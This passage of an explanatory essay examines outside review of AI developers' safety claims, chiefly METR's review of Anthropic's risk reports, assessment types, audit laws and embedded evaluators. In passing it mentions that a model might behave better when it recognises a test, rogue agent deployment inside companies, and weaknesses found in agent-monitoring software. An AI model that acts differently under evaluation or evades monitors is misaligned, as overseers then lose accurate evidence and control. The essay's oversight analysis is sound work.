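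METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but objected to the evidence for it. These objections were undercutting defeaters, in the terms of an assurance case. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence became available only after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

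### What METR saw and what changed

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave it a confidential document with an internal review of the report, some results from the company's monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions. METR could also use material from an earlier review, including unpublished passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.

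METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It then wrote two final versions, one covering Anthropic's risk report as published and the other allowing for two changes it expected Anthropic to make. These were a correct account of the missing survey answer, and the word "modest" in the description of the software improvements. METR expected no change to the overall rating, and it kept its more serious objections to the reasoning in both versions.

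METR advises people to read the version of its review that covers the original report. This is good practice because otherwise a claimant can make its first draft look better than it was by correcting errors before publication. Someone who read only the updated review would see METR's verdict that Anthropic had presented its evidence adequately.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR hopes that in future Anthropic will be able to remove confidential details but not block a whole review.

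In an earlier case, METR disputed how well Anthropic's tests could detect a problem. Anthropic had assessed whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it, and METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. The assessment had probably missed other faults as well. Here too, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

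### Checking an argument and testing a system

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment checks the developer's work. The assessor may repeat the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods to find out whether the developer's claim still holds.

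By these definitions, the Center for AI Safety's repetition of OpenAI's scores was confirmatory, and so were METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. Confirmatory work can find a badly worded survey question or a gap in an argument without anyone using the model. However, the assessor reads how safeguards are meant to work and may never see them operate. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this limit, and adds that a review describes the situation on one date and can become outdated as the system changes.

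In adversarial testing, one kind of robustness assessment, people try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. A failed attack, like a red team's failed break-in, is hard to interpret, and members of the public may find a better method after the model is released. In other, more open-ended robustness assessments, the assessor decides which abilities or behaviour to study and how, and may find a risk that the developer never considered.

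METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without the company's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR made the assessment itself instead of reviewing a developer's, so it did not have to start from the developer's list of what might go wrong. It still depended on the companies for information about what happens inside them.

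The Frontier Model Forum also describes a third kind of work, where outside experts help a developer with its own assessment, such as by designing tests in a field its staff do not know well. Companies may list these experts alongside independent assessors, but their job is to help produce the developer's claim rather than challenge it.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires them to have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at the company. The policy also warns against reviewers whose success depends entirely on further work from Anthropic and similar companies. The chairman of the American audit regulator had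 the same worry about outside reviewers whom audit firms choose and pay.

According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers since 29 April 2026. METR had delivered both versions of its review two days before this requirement took effect.

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In early 2026 it made a similar decision about Opus 4.6 using the survey that METR criticised. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it does not have to obtain an outside review.

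The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of any risk report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same report, thezvi (2026) says he would at least ask for a review next time.

The current policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR had in the spring. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They are supposed to receive the report with almost nothing removed and to comment within 30 days.

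Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to assess the information and the reasoning, state any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They do not have to search for evidence that the claim is false, and they cannot stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report too.

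Some of the challenge comes from inside the company. The policy requires Anthropic to ask its own staff for weaknesses in each draft and to show the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. For its first such report, in 2025, Anthropic also had an internal Stress-Testing Team. That team and METR both saw the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether removing them was right (Anthropic, 2025). Of the bank regulators' conditions for effective challenge, employees meet expertise more easily than independence and influence.

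### Why developers prefer cooperation

Developers have several reasons to invite selected reviewers rather than open their records to anyone who wants to challenge a claim. A detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. Training data and model weights are valuable secrets, and someone could steal them if an assessor stores them carelessly. The Frontier Model Forum therefore favours giving assessors only the information they need, once they have shown that they can protect it. It also notes that few organisations have the skills for this work, and that ongoing discussion lets developers and assessors clear up misunderstandings.

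METR's review is a good argument for cooperation. Its clearest factual correction was of a miscount involving an employee who never answered the survey question, and METR knew about that employee only because Anthropic had told it. A hostile outsider working from the public report could have criticised the survey's size but would probably not have found the miscount.

There is also a case for keeping some internal reviews private. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a trade association's warning that companies will examine themselves less thoroughly if they have to publish the results. NTIA accepted that companies have better access to their own systems and that internal evaluation was more developed than independent evaluation. It still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough,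 because companies may judge themselves less strictly than outsiders would.

These reasons justify some limits on access and on publishing technical details, but they are much weaker grounds for letting the developer choose every reviewer or veto a whole review. A developer could protect its secrets just as well if someone else chose the reviewer from a list of organisations with good security.

### Audit laws and promises

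A law can require AI developers to be audited, rather than leaving the decision to them. Illinois SB 315 deals with such audits. How much a legally required audit challenges a developer depends largely on the question the auditor must answer. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety policy can refute the claim that it did, but this check doesn't show whether the policy is strong enough. Anthropic includes a similar check, about once a year, in its voluntary policy, and says there that the check covers procedure and not results.

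NTIA suggested a wider set of questions for AI audits, including whether the system performs as claimed, whether the company has reduced the risks enough, and whether someone with sufficient power who did not build the system has reviewed it. Wider questions require more judgement from the auditor. Auditors who can be sued for wrongly approving a system have a reason to prefer narrow yes-or-no questions, which one organisation that advised NTIA recommended. A law can also require an audit without requiring anyone to publish the findings or delay a release because of them, so legislators have to write both requirements into the law.

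In September 2026, OpenAI put forward a proposal based on safety cases. A developer that writes its own safety case can choose which objections to answer. For the case to be properly challenged, someone outside the company would need the right to add objections, known as defeaters, and to publish any that remain unanswered. Blocking a release would require a further rule that the developer must answer them before releasing the model.

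In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to do the same. There is a small precedent. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found weaknesses in it.

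An evaluator inside the company can see records as staff create them. In METR's reviews, the most reassuring evidence came after release. An embedded evaluator could look for contrary evidence before release, while the company can still change its plans. But someone who works beside the developers may come to share their assumptions, as an audit reviewer may after months of helpful conversations with the audit team. The companies could reduce that risk by rotating the evaluators and having them report to someone outside. They would also have to separately give evaluators a duty to challenge the company's claims, the freedom to publish what they find, and the power to delay a release, because working inside the company does not in itself provide any of these.
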